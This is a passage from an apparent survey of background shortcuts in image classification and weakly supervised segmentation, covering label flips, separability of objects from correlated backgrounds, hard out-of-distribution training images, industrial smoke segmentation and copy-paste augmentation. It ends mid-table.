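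Li's main experiment separates the search for the worst backgrounds from the test of their effect. Li used half of 40 classifiers to find the hardest way to assign one background to each kind of object, then tested the other half on new photographs. The analysis included only the 14 test classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when Li pasted objects back into their own scenes. Their accuracy averaged 50.3 per cent over random assignments and 43.7 per cent on the hardest one. This drop of 6.6 points is much less dramatic than the figure of 87.5 per cent, but it holds for classifiers and photographs that were not used to find the hardest assignment. Most of the drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

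*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that classifiers built from image generators are also highly sensitive to the background. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined predictions position by position and found that, for some classes, the background still triggered the class in nearly every image after a mask covered the object. Basketball is one such class, and the players and the court seem to be enough to trigger it.

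That paper also gives a reason to be careful with masks. After a spider was retouched out of a photograph, the network labelled the background "spider web". The label changed to "garden spider" when a mask was added where the spider had been. The shape of a mask can evidently reveal the object it hides.

### Right outline, wrong class

All of these tests measure how well a network names an object. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) tested how segmentation networks perform when the usual scene changes. They trained the networks on full human-drawn masks, which show where objects end.

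One dataset was a version of Waterbirds with masks, where the correlated cue was land or water. The other contained cats and dogs from COCO, where the cue was an indoor or outdoor scene. The researchers derived the scene from existing labels for surfaces such as floor and grass, and a manual check of 200 images agreed with the result in 99 per cent of the clear cases. For each dataset they built two training sets of almost the same size. Every combination of class and scene was equally common in one, while 95 per cent of the images in the other had the matching scene, such as cats indoors and dogs outdoors. The test sets contained all four combinations in equal numbers.

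A correlation of 95 per cent is realistic for these animals. By the same labels, about 94 per cent of COCO cats with a clear scene were indoors, and about 94 per cent of the dogs were outdoors.

To count label flips, Achara and colleagues took all pixels that truly belong to an object and calculated

$$\text{Flip} = \frac{\text{object pixels labelled as the other object class}}{\text{all object pixels}}$$

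The network labelled the remaining object pixels either correctly or as background, in which case they count as missed. The table gives the three shares, in per cent, for networks trained with the ordinary loss. MiT-B2 is a transformer.

| Data and network | Correct / flipped / missed, balanced training | Correct / flipped / missed, 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 91.6 / 5.7 / 2.6 | 83.4 / 12.6 / 4.0 |
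| Birds, MiT-B2 | 91.5 / 6.1 / 2.4 | 87.1 / 10.0 / 2.9 |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 80.6 / 8.4 / 11.0 | 77.4 / 11.6 / 10.9 |
| Cats and dogs, MiT-B2 | 90.1 / 2.5 / 7.4 | 88.3 / 3.3 / 8.3 |

For birds, the stronger correlation mostly increased flips, while the share of missed pixels changed little. The networks still detected the bird but more often labeled some or all of it as the wrong class. For cats and dogs, the effect was smaller and less consistent: flips increased in six of the eight combinations of network and training method and decreased in the other two. Neither Group DRO nor a method that mixes backgrounds during training removed the problem on either dataset.

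When Achara and colleagues replaced the test background with a uniform colour, the networks trained at 95 per cent correlation still tended to flip more than those trained on balanced data, especially on birds. This suggests that the correlation had also affected how the networks represented the objects themselves.

A flipped label is a different error from the spill described earlier, but the two can receive the same score. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels of an image. One network labels all of those pixels "dog", along with 100 pixels of carpet. Another finds the dog's exact outline but labels half of the pixels inside it "cat".

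| | Mask includes carpet | Half the dog labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| IoU for the dog class | 50% | 50% |
| IoU for any object, ignoring the class | 50% | 100% |
| Correct / flipped / missed | 100 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |

A model can assign the dog's pixels to the wrong class, or it can include the carpet in the dog's mask. Both errors lower the IoU for the dog class, so that score cannot distinguish them. The flip rate is not a general measure of shortcuts either, because it covers only pixels on the object, and a mask that includes the carpet still gets a perfect result. Detecting both errors requires a count of flips and an overlap score that ignores the class.

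In weakly supervised segmentation, misplaced masks are mainly a problem in the seeds, while class flips matter more in the final network. The labels of the training images are known, so a method can discard the maps of classes that an image does not contain. An indoor dog therefore cannot be labeled as a cat in the pseudo-mask unless the image also contains a cat. The final network does not have these labels for a new image, so it can still make this mistake.

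### The case for keeping context

The background can still help a classifier. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against calling every frequent combination of object and background spurious. Some species of fungi grow only in certain surroundings, and a blurred or partly hidden object may be impossible to identify without its setting.

For a network trained on ordinary images, Xiao and colleagues estimate that about 35 per cent of ImageNet-9 test images needed their background for a correct prediction, while the background caused an error in only about 3 per cent. The larger figure is probably too high, because it counts an image as needing its background if the network failed when the object was pasted onto a random background, and the pasting itself causes some of those failures. Even so, the background in ordinary photographs helped the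 network much more often than it caused errors.

To measure how removing context affects accuracy, Janouskova and colleagues used a detector to find the object, then ran the same classifier on the whole image and on a crop around the object. They also combined the two by choosing the prediction with the higher confidence, after adjusting for how much the region looked like an object. The table gives the accuracy of a ConvNeXt network, in per cent.

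| Test set | Whole image | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35 | 82.23 | 83.38 |
| Hard ImageNet (classes closely tied to their background) | 81.33 | 76.40 | 81.33 |
| Animals, common background | 87.26 | 89.15 | 89.96 |
| Animals, rare background | 71.62 | 77.64 | 77.69 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual scenes and positions) | 25.70 | 39.25 | 37.86 |

Cropping lowered accuracy by almost nothing on ImageNet as a whole, but by nearly 5 points on the classes most closely tied to their background. It clearly helped on unusual scenes. On fungi, a network trained on crops scored 45.0 per cent, compared with 47.6 for one that used whole images. SigLIP2, an image-text model, lost 5 points on ImageNet and 17 on Hard ImageNet, more than ConvNeXt did.

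Some of these losses come from bad crops. Results on Hard ImageNet improved when Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the correct class name, which a real system would not have. However, cropping to a box still leaves a little of the surroundings. Bersch and colleagues removed them by placing accurately outlined objects on black, white or noise backgrounds, and accuracy dropped by 12 to 16 points. That figure probably overstates the value of context, because such backgrounds are unfamiliar to the models. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports a similar effect in image search, where removing the surroundings spoiled many more results than it corrected and made objects resemble others on plain backgrounds.

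In segmentation, the argument for using context applies to naming an object, not to outlining it. Water is good evidence that a blurred shape is a boat, but it is not part of the boat. A network trained on accurate masks can use the water to identify the boat and still leave the water out of the mask. This is harder with a class activation map, because any water that raises the score for "boat" also appears in the map.

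A classifier that ignores the background may therefore be less accurate but still produce better seeds. This is acceptable in a two-stage pipeline, because the classifier only has to locate classes already given in the labels, and the segmentation network trained afterwards can learn to use context again. Single-stage methods have less freedom because they use the same features to locate classes and to segment the image.

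## Trains and rails: what image labels cannot tell apart

A classifier can learn to ignore the background only if something in its training distinguishes the background from the object. If rails appear in nearly every photograph of a train, image labels may not be enough to keep the rails out of the train's mask.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, worked out when this happens. They studied object localisation, a related task in which each image shows one class and the method marks where the object is. Localisation methods use the same maps that segmentation methods turn into seeds.

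### When no threshold works

Choe and colleagues treat an image as a collection of small patches and a CAM as a patch classifier. The class score is the average of the map's values, so training the score to match the label also trains a score for each patch. They make two assumptions in the method's favour. The first is that every patch shows one visual element, or cue, from a finite list, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. The second is that the classifier has learned its task perfectly, so the map gives each patch the true probability that an image with that cue has the class label.

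Write $Y=1$ for an image with the label, $M^{\text{fg}}$ for a cue that belongs to the object and $M^{\text{bg}}$ for one that belongs to the background. A threshold that keeps every object patch and no background patch exists if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{bg}})} \ge 1$$

for practically every pair of an object cue and a background cue.

The proof is short. If every object cue scores higher than every background cue, a threshold fits between the two groups. If some background cue scores higher than some object cue, any threshold low enough to keep the object cue also keeps the background cue. (Choe and colleagues assume that scores vary continuously, which rules out exact ties. With a finite list of cues, ties can occur, and then the ratio has to be greater than 1.)

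### Counting rails and carriages

As an example, suppose a training set contains the four kinds of patch below (the counts are invented). Carriage windows look like bus windows, so window patches also occur in images without a train.

| Patch | Part of the train? | In images labelled "train" | In other images | Share from "train" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive front | yes | 200 | 0 | 100% |
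| Carriage window | yes | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Rail | no | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Sky | no | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The last column is the score that a perfect classifier gives each patch. Rail scores higher than carriage window, so no threshold keeps both parts of the train and leaves out the rails. The next table shows the result of each threshold on the images labelled "train", which contain 500 patches of train.

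| Threshold | Patches kept | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | front | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Between 75% and 90% | front, rail | 31% | 40% | 21% |
| Between 20% and 75% | front, window, rail | 53% | 100% | 53% |

The mask with the highest IoU includes all the rails. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

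In an extended version of the paper, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the researchers use Bayes' rule to show what would help. For the counts above, the ratio is

$$\frac{p(\text{train} \mid \text{window})}{p(\text{train} \mid \text{rail})} = \frac{p(\text{window} \mid \text{train})}{p(\text{rail} \mid \text{train})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{rail})}{p(\text{window})} = \frac{300}{450} \cdot \frac{500}{400} = 0.83$$

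One way to make the train separable from the rails is to add photographs of trains that show more of the under-represented part, here the windows. This would take more than 600 extra window patches, in photographs that show no additional rails. The other way is to add images that show rails but no trains. Just over 100 extra rail patches would bring the score of rail below 75 per cent, and a threshold could then separate the train from everything else.

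Choe and colleagues illustrate the bad case with a duck's feet, which take up far fewer pixels than water in photographs of ducks. But if the feet appeared only in images labelled "duck", they would score 100 per cent however rare they were, and no background could score higher. So an object cue can score lower than a background cue only if it also appears in images without the label, either because other things look like it or because labels are missing.

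Even without ambiguous parts, image labels cannot separate an object from a background that never appears without it. If the 50 rail patches in other images did not exist, rail would score 100 per cent, the same as the locomotive front. The labels would then fit two definitions of "train" equally well, one with rails and one without, and more data of this kind could not decide between them. A single correctly labelled photograph of empty rails would rule out the first definition, which counts rails as part of a train and would therefore require the label "train". But one exception has little effect on a classifier trained on average loss, as the Waterbirds experiments showed, so the classifier may not learn the distinction even when the data contain the necessary information.

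### How far the argument reaches

Choe and colleagues conclude that no localisation method can succeed when the ratio is below 1. The proof covers less than that, because it applies only to methods that score patches separately by this probability and then apply a threshold. A method can bring in other information, such as saliency maps or text. Positions in a deep network also respond to a large part of the image, so a classifier may be able to tell a carriage window above rails from a bus window above a road. (The same property allows the rails to raise the score of neighbouring positions.)

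Developers of localisation methods had also been using information about object positions without counting it as supervision. Choe and colleagues found that they had chosen thresholds and other settings by looking at example maps or comparing scores on the test set. When the researchers tuned every method on the same small set of images with known object locations, plain CAM averaged a localisation score of 63.8 per cent over three datasets and three networks, and the best of five later methods averaged 64.0. A simple network trained directly on the small set averaged 75.7.

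These scores show that the later methods had made little progress, but not that correlated backgrounds were the reason, because the methods were mostly designed to cover more of the object. Every image in one of the datasets contains a bird, and Choe and colleagues suspect that adding images without birds would improve the results. Kou, Zhao and colleagues (2019) had already collected background images from the internet for localisation in *Add Pixel-Level Supervision for Free*, although they too were mainly concerned with maps that covered too little of the object.

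### Collecting rails without trains

Lee, Choe, Oh and colleagues applied the second remedy to segmentation in 2022. Their method, W-OoD, adds hard out-of-distribution images to the training set. These images contain none of the target classes, but the classifier predicts one anyway, as when it classifies empty rails as a train.

The natural source is the images that dataset builders discard. The builders of Pascal VOC 2007, for instance, gave annotators 44,269 candidate images and kept 9,963. Lee and colleagues could not recover the discarded images, so they took candidates from another collection, OpenImages, and used its labels to remove images containing any of the 20 VOC classes.

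Training on most of the remaining images would improve the classifier little. A fish in an aquarium looks nothing like a train, so labelling it "no train" doesn't correct a mistake. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a classifier trained on VOC on the candidates and kept only images with a predicted probability of at least 0.5 for some class.

Many high-scoring images really do contain the class, because the OpenImages labels are incomplete, and a person has to remove them. If a share *r* of the images contains the class, the reviewer has to check *n*/(1 − *r*) images to obtain *n* usable ones. Lee and colleagues ended up with 5,190. If *r* were 20 per cent, the value they use as an example, that would mean checking about 6,500 images. At the one second per class that Bearman and colleagues estimated, the work would take less than two hours if the reviewer looked only for the suspected class,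 and about 36 hours for all 20 classes, compared with 59 hours for the VOC training set. (Lee and colleagues have published the list of images, so others need not repeat the work.)

### Two ways to use the images

W-OoD uses the new images in two loss terms. The first is the ordinary classification loss with a label of zero for all 20 classes. For an image of empty rails, this loss penalises the classifier for any probability it gives to "train", "boat" or any other class.

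The second term acts on the feature vector just before the last layer. Lee and colleagues compute these vectors for the hard images and sort them into 50 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They considered grouping the images by the class the classifier had wrongly predicted, but lakes and trees can both be mistaken for birds, and they have little else in common. For a training image *x* with class labels $y_c$, the loss is

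$$L_d = \sum_{c:\,y_c=1} d(x, P_c^{\text{in}}) - \sum_{k \in K} d(x, P_k^{\text{ood}})$$

where *d* is the distance from the image's feature vector to the centre of a cluster. $P_c^{\text{in}}$ contains the training images of class *c*, $P_k^{\text{ood}}$ is a cluster of hard images, and *K* is the set of the ten clusters nearest to *x*. The loss falls when a photograph of a train moves closer to other trains and further from empty rails. If rails contribute to the features of both, the network can achieve this by making the features respond less to rails.

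Suppose a train photograph is at a distance of 3 from the centre of the train class, and only two clusters of hard images count, at distances of 4 and 5. The loss is 3 − (4 + 5) = −6. If the distances to the two clusters grow to 6 and 7 while the distance to the class centre stays at 3, the loss falls to 3 − (6 + 7) = −10.

The formula doesn't limit how far this can go, so the term needs a small weight, which was 0.007 in the main experiments. With weights between 0.003 and 0.01, the seeds scored between 52.2 and 53.3 per cent mIoU. When 40 per cent of the clusters counted instead of 20 per cent, the best of four much smaller weights gave only 51.0 per cent.

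The next table gives the contribution of each part to the seeds of IRN, the method that served as the baseline.

| Training loss | Seed mIoU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary labels only | 49.5 |
| Plus the zero label for hard images | 50.0 |
| Plus the push away from hard images | 52.3 |
| Plus the pull towards the image's own class | 53.3 |

The zero label corresponds directly to the remedy that Choe and colleagues proposed, but it adds only half a point. Most of the improvement comes from the push on the features. The hard images evidently contain useful information that the ordinary loss does not extract well, perhaps because a large network can learn the new images as exceptions and keep using rails elsewhere. An experiment with the same number of easy background images would help show how much of the effect depends on the images being hard and how much comes from spreading out the features.

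### What the added images changed

If the added images reduce spill, precision should rise more than recall, and it did for all three methods Lee and colleagues tested. The table gives the seed scores (%) on the VOC training images without and with W-OoD.

| Method | mIoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRN | 49.5 / 53.3 | 61.9 / 66.5 | 72.7 / 73.2 |
| SEAM | 54.8 / 55.9 | 67.2 / 68.5 | 76.5 / 76.7 |
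| AdvCAM | 55.5 / 59.1 | 66.8 / 71.5 | 77.6 / 77.9 |

SEAM and AdvCAM are designed to mark more of the object. W-OoD raised AdvCAM's precision by 4.7 points without reducing recall, so it avoided the usual trade-off between spill and missing parts. The improvement remained after refinement, with the finished pseudo-masks from IRN rising from 66.3 to 71.1 per cent, a larger gain than that of the seeds. The final network trained on AdvCAM's masks improved from 67.5 to 69.8 on the validation images.

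Part of this gain came with just 20 hard images, one per class, which raised the IRN seeds from 49.8 to 51.8 on average over five repetitions. The results varied considerably with the choice of images. One image per class hardly changes how often rails appear without a train, so this 2.0-point gain probably comes from the push on the features, and the counting argument does not explain it. Less of the gain carried over to the final AdvCAM network, which scored 68.1 with 20 hard images and 69.0 with 500.

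Lee and colleagues also asked whether an annotator with a fixed budget should label more ordinary images or more hard ones. Replacing some ordinary training images with hard ones improved the seeds. Training on 2,000 ordinary images and 100 hard ones matched the result from all 10,582 ordinary images.

IRN seeds were better after W-OoD for 18 of the 21 classes, counting background as a class. Trains, aeroplanes, boats, birds and horses gained the most, and all five have familiar backgrounds. The table gives the IoU, in per cent, of a few classes in the final segmentation of the validation images.

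| Class | AdvCAM | AdvCAM with W-OoD |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 70.9 | 81.3 |
| Boat | 63.7 | 68.5 |
| Aeroplane | 76.9 | 80.1 |
| Cow | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Sheep | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Dining table | 36.2 | 31.1 |

The small changes for cows and sheep fit the low confusion ratios that another method showed for these animals, which suggest there was little spill to remove.

Results for dining tables became clearly worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the correlation had been helping, because many of the human-drawn masks for "dining table" include the plates, cutlery and food on it. The hard images show such objects without a dining table and have the label "no dining table", so the classifier learns to leave them out of the map. The map may then be closer to the actual table but further from the mask used to score it. Lee and colleagues show examples that fit this explanation, and scoring the same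 maps against corrected masks would test it. The classifier may also find fewer tables because plates and food hide most of the surface.

If the explanation is right, the two sources of labels differ on what counts as part of a table. That is a matter of convention, so more photographs cannot resolve the difference.

### Smoke and chimneys

Lee and colleagues argue that images collected for the target classes, which they call in-distribution data, are "fundamentally limited" as evidence about some backgrounds. In their view, a model whose training images always show trains on rails cannot learn that the rails are not part of the train. As support, they note that pasting objects into other scenes, which uses no new images, had raised the IRN seeds only to 50.8 per cent.

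Zhang and Hsu's study of industrial smoke seems to contradict this. Using only image labels, they tried to stop a classifier from marking chimneys as smoke, and they report a large improvement. Their method uses the differences between a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In their experiments, the ResNet-50's maps located the smoke fairly well but had blurred edges, while the transformer's maps had sharper edges but more often marked the surroundings.

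Zhang and Hsu first trained the ResNet on the labels "smoke" and "no smoke" and froze it. They then trained the transformer on the same labels with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \left(1 - \cos(f_{\text{transformer}}, f_{\text{ResNet}})\right)$$

where each *f* is a network's feature vector averaged over all positions. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the second term rewards the transformer for features that resemble those of the ResNet. A learned linear layer converts both sets of features to the same size. The table gives the IoU for smoke, in per cent.

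| Method | Smoke IoU |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer alone | 13.18 |
| ResNet-50 alone | 26.10 |
| ResNet-50 with an extra module to constrain the object's shape | 33.56 |
| Transformer trained to resemble the ResNet | 47.37 |
| The same, refined with a CRF and the Segment Anything Model | 52.93 |
| Transformer trained on full masks | 68.27 |

The relevant score is 47.37, since the Segment Anything Model learned from masks. It is almost 14 points above the best ResNet score, but IoU cannot show how much of that gain came from removing chimneys, because sharper edges and better coverage of the smoke also raise it. Zhang and Hsu did not measure how much of the map fell on chimneys, and their only direct evidence of this is example maps. They also tested only on patches with visible smoke, so the scores don't penalize a map for marking an idle chimney in a smoke-free patch.

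The training data were also less restrictive than the case Lee and colleagues describe. Of the 2,488 training images, 1,556 show smoke and 932 do not. They come from cameras that monitor industrial sites in the IJmond region of the Netherlands, so the smoke-free images probably show many of the same chimneys. If every image contained equally many chimney patches, only 63 per cent of those patches would come from images with smoke, compared with 100 per cent of patches that appeared only in smoke. A threshold could separate the two. The labels may therefore have contained enough information to exclude the chimneys, even though the ordinary classifiers did not use it.

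Zhang and Hsu were concerned that the scenes varied too little, and they added training images from two other collections as out-of-distribution data. One was the *Project RISE* video dataset (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which contains 12,567 clips from 19 fixed views of three industrial facilities, chosen to cover the places where smoke comes out. Smoke appears in 41 per cent of the clips. The rest show the same kinds of site without smoke, so they are equivalent to images of rails without trains. Some also show steam, which is easy to mistake for smoke.

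The other collection, SMOKE5K, supplied images of smoke without chimneys. Yan, Zhang and Barnes (2023), in *Transmission-Guided Bayesian Generative Model for Smoke Segmentation*, assembled it from 1,400 real and 4,000 synthetic images for work on wildfires. The classifier may have learned little about factories from it, however. Tao and Hsu (2025), in *Bridging Synthetic and Real-World Domains*, point out that industrial smoke differs from natural smoke in colour, density and transparency, and that models trained on natural smoke perform poorly on industrial smoke.

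The smoke study is therefore consistent with the claim that in-distribution data are limited. It used image labels, as W-OoD did, but it also had images of chimneys without smoke and smoke without chimneys, some from outside the original dataset. Zhang and Hsu report no result without the added collections, so it is unknown how much those collections contributed.

The test was also close to the training conditions. *IJmond Industrial Smoke Segmentation Dataset* (Hsu and Touska, 2026) describes what appear to be the same 900 test images, which all come from three stationary cameras. Only seven show no smoke. According to Tao and Hsu, an earlier set of IJmond images, probably the source of the training data, shows the same panoramic views. In the camera-trap experiments, results at familiar locations poorly predicted results at new ones. A stricter test could use Hsu and Touska's split by camera,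 which has one camera for training and the other two for testing.

The size of the improvement also depends on settings that Zhang and Hsu compared on images with masks. The IoU ranged from 38.55 to 47.37 as $\lambda$ varied from 0.3 to 1.5, and replacing the cosine with other distance measures lowered it to 38.39 or 33.74. All these scores are above 33.56, so the improvement does not depend on one particular setting. However, the 47.37 score relies on the kind of hidden location information that Choe and colleagues criticised.

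Training two networks to agree does not by itself supply the information missing from the labels. If the ResNet relies on chimneys, the extra loss trains the transformer to rely on them too. The method can work when the ResNet already relies more on smoke than on chimneys, because of its architecture or its earlier training on ImageNet. To measure how strong that tendency is, researchers could train both networks only on images in which every chimney is smoking and all smoke has a chimney beneath it. If the maps still left out the chimneys, the labels could not explain why.

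## Pasting objects into other scenes

Lee and colleagues weakened the link between trains and rails by collecting photographs of rails without trains. Another option is to cut trains out of the existing photographs and paste them into scenes without rails. This needs no new images, but it needs outlines to cut along, and in weakly supervised segmentation the only available outlines come from the biased classifier.

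### Context Decoupling Augmentation

Su, Sun and colleagues (2021) say their paper, *Context Decoupling Augmentation for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, was the first to use pasting in this field. Their method, CDA, first trains an existing segmentation method, such as IRN, and runs it on the training images to produce object masks. It cuts out a masked object only if the image has one class label and the mask fills between 10 and 70 per cent of the frame. Su and colleagues reason that images with one class are easier to segment, that a very large mask probably includes background, and that a very small one probably misses much of the object.

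CDA then continues training the classifier. Half of each batch is ordinary training images, and the other half is copies of those images with one cut-out added. CDA resizes and rotates the cut-out at random, pastes it at a random position and adds its class to the image's labels. It only pastes objects from classes that the image does not already contain, and it draws new combinations in every round.

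Training on pairs, each made up of a photograph and a copy with an object pasted in, helps to show the classifier where the evidence for a label is. Suppose the program pastes a train into a photograph of a street. Both images show the street, but only one has the label "train", so the street cannot explain the difference in labels. Seeds scored 50.8 per cent mIoU when the classifier trained on such pairs and 50.1 per cent when it trained on the pasted images alone.

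In the previous section's example, pasting adds patches of carriage windows to the set of images labelled "train" without adding patches of rails. It does not add rails to images without that label, and the original photographs of trains on rails stay in the training set. Pasting therefore provides only the more demanding of the two remedies in that example.

### Mixing images without masks

Mixup, CutOut and CutMix are general methods for varying training images and need no masks. Mixup blends two whole images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. CutOut blacks out a random area and leaves the labels unchanged. CutMix replaces a random rectangle with a piece of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

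None of these methods uses the object's location. Mixup turns a train on rails into a faint train on faint rails. CutOut can hide the train and leave the rails, but the image keeps the label "train". CutMix can copy a rectangle of bare rails into a street scene and give the result part of the label "train", which teaches the model the shortcut.

Su and colleagues compared the methods by the quality of IRN's seeds on the VOC training images.

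| Change to the training images | Seed mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3 |
| Whole image rotated | 48.5 |
| Mixup, best of three settings | 49.0 |
| CutOut | 48.9 |
| CutMix | 49.2 |
| Cut-outs pasted at random sizes | 49.8 |
| Cut-outs also rotated | 50.8 |

Pasting gave the best seeds, but without rotation its lead over CutMix was only 0.6 points. With one score per setting, a difference that small could be due to chance. The seed score fell to 48.9 with two cut-outs per image and 47.8 with three, probably because the extra cut-outs covered too much of the original objects.

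Su and colleagues don't report precision or recall, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less spill onto the background. Their example maps show less of the track around a train, but also more of a cat's body. Pasting an object over part of a dog encourages the classifier to use the rest of the dog, as CutOut does, and this could improve coverage without changing how the classifier uses the background. The final segmentation networks also improved, by 1.6 to 2.5 points on the VOC validation images with three base methods.

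### Trains pasted with their rails

If the original mask includes rails, CDA pastes them along with the train. Its two filters do little to prevent this. Rails have no label, so an image of a train on rails counts as having one class. If the train fills 25 per cent of the frame and the rails in the mask fill another 15 per cent, the total of 40 per cent is well within the size limits. After pasting, the two copies of the street differ by both a train and a piece of track, and either could explain the new label.

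The invented patch counts show how much of this error pasting can tolerate. Carriage windows appeared 300 times in images labelled "train" and 100 times in others, while rails appeared 450 and 50 times. Suppose pasting adds *n* window patches, each accompanied by *r* rail patches on average, and ignore the contents of the scenes underneath. Windows become better evidence for "train" than rails when

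$$\frac{300+n}{400+n} > \frac{450+rn}{500+rn}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n(1-2r) > 600$$

With clean cut-outs, *r* is zero and just over 600 windows are enough. It takes more than 1,200 if there is one rail patch for every four windows, and no amount of pasting is enough if there is one for every two.

Su and colleagues do not report how accurate their cut-outs were. If they used refined masks, as their description suggests, the cut-outs were probably more accurate than the seeds, since IRN's pseudo-masks scored 65.9 per cent and its seeds 48.3. But these scores are averages over all classes, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the train cut-outs were.

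A stronger segmentation model can supply better outlines. *ForAug*, which is designed for classification, uses Grounded SAM, a system that outlines objects named in a text prompt. It produces up to three masks per image and fills the hole behind each with an inpainting network, which invents plausible content for a missing region. It then chooses the mask with the highest score, which is mainly

$$\log P(\text{class} \mid \text{cut-out}) + \log\left(1 - P(\text{class} \mid \text{background})\right)$$

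where *P* is the average probability from six classifiers trained on the original dataset. The second term is meant to reject masks that leave part of the object behind.

However, biased classifiers could make this score favour masks that include rails. Suppose they give a train probability of 0.90 to a cleanly cut train and 0.60 to the remaining scene, which contains the rails. The score is log 0.90 + log 0.40 = −1.02. If another mask takes in the rails too, the probabilities might be 0.95 for the cut-out and 0.05 for the background, which gives a higher score of −0.10. The full formula also penalises large cut-outs, but the second mask would still score higher if the masks covered 25 and 40 per cent of the frame. The problem can only arise if a candidate mask includes the rails, which should be uncommon because the prompts name the object.

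*Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (Baker, Emigh and Brockmeier, 2025) uses pasting to learn the mask itself. Its network predicts a mask, pastes the masked object onto a background and adjusts the mask so that the composites resemble real images of objects. A mask covering the whole image would meet this goal, because the composite would be identical to the original photograph. To prevent this, the method sorts backgrounds into clusters, pastes each object onto a background from a different cluster and compares the result with real images of objects on that cluster's backgrounds. A mask that includes the old background then produces composites that don't resemble those images.

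Pasting objects into other scenes can remove a background that varies independently of the object, but not one that always accompanies it. On sonar images of shipwrecks, the masks often included the wreck's acoustic shadow, which appears beside the wreck on any seabed. Rails would pose the same problem if they appeared with every train in the data. Baker and colleagues state that their method assumes the object and background are independent, and that this is often untrue of natural photographs. On bird photographs, their masks had an overlap score of 35.6 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for the best of eight other methods.

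### Paste edges as a new shortcut

Pasting could also introduce a new shortcut. Colour and sharpness change abruptly at the edge of a pasted object, and a network could learn to recognise that edge instead of the object.

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, measured this effect in detectors for particular household products, such as one brand of cereal. They trained the detectors on composites and tested them on real kitchen scenes, which contain no pasted edges. The table gives mean average precision in per cent.

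| Treatment of the edges in training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also adjusts the lighting | 58.4 |
| A mixture of treatments | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with different treatments | 73.7 |
| As above, plus pasted objects that are not targets | 76.2 |

Varying the edges helped more than smoothing them in one way. The method in the last row adds edges around objects that the detector has to ignore, so an edge no longer reliably indicates a target. *DeePaste* (2021) addresses the same problem by leaving a narrow gap around the pasted object and filling it with an inpainting network.

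Edges seem to matter less for broad categories of object. In *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), researchers trained separate detectors for five VOC classes. Average precision was 50.7 per cent with the original images and 33.8 when every training object was a cut-out in a random scene. When the researchers instead enlarged each object slightly and pasted it back in the same place, the score was 51.6. Those objects had pasted edges too, so edges alone cannot explain the drop of 17 points. The researchers attribute it mainly to the loss of context. (They print 48.7 as the average for the original images, but the five class scores they list average 50.7.)

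The same study tested pasting in segmentation with human-drawn masks. Adding objects at random positions changed the VOC score from 63.3 to 63.1 per cent, while placing them where a separate network predicted that class raised it to 65.4. This is compatible with the results of CDA, which uses pasting only to train the classifier that produces the seeds. That classifier needs less context than the final network does.

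Su and colleagues found that Gaussian smoothing lowered their seed scores slightly, from 49.8 to 49.6 without rotation and from 50.8 to 50.4 with it. Edges may be a weaker cue in their task because an edge shows that an image contains a pasted object but not the object's class. But in CDA a pasted edge always comes with an extra label, and the detection results suggest that using one kind of smoothing is a weak test. Pasting in unlabelled cut-outs of other objects would be a better test.

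### Mixing and suppressing frequencies

A method can also change the appearance of a scene without cutting anything out. *Phase Concentration and Shortcut Suppression for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Kwon, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines its position. Phase carries much of the information about shape, while magnitude carries more about texture. (This is a different team from the Kwon and colleagues who wrote *Learning to Detour*.)

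The first part of the method mixes magnitudes inside a vision transformer. If *X* and *X′* are the features of two images at the eighth layer, the mixed features are

$$\bar{X} = F^{-1}\left(0.3\,|F(X)| + 0.7\,|F(X')|,\ \angle F(X)\right)$$

where *F* is the Fourier transform, the bars denote magnitude and ∠ denotes phase. A wave with magnitude 10 in the first image and 4 in the second gets a magnitude of 5.8 but keeps its phase from the first. Training rewards the network for predicting the first image's labels from the mixed features and for producing nearly the same map as before.

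This changes the object and background together, so it does not break their association the way a clean cut-out does. It may reduce reliance on the texture of water or grass, but it would probably reduce reliance on rails less, because their shape remains.

The second part suppresses frequencies that may serve as shortcuts. Kwon and colleagues remove one frequency at a time from 100 images of each class and record how much the classification loss increases. During training, they weaken the frequencies whose removal increases the loss most, and again require the model to predict the correct labels and produce a similar map. They repeat the measurement every three passes through the data.

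An influential frequency could come from the object, in which case it is not a shortcut. To check, Kwon and colleagues kept only some influential high frequencies of each class early in training. The network still recognised 88 per cent of the bird images, but it also predicted "bird" for 16 per cent of the images without birds. For trains, the figures were 93 and 0.7 per cent, so the network could identify trains from those frequencies with few false alarms.

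The table shows the effect of each part on the VOC training images, in per cent. It compares the raw maps at a recall of about 80 per cent. The refined maps also use the transformer's attention, which measures how strongly the transformer connects different patches.

| Training | Raw precision | Raw mIoU | Refined precision | Refined mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
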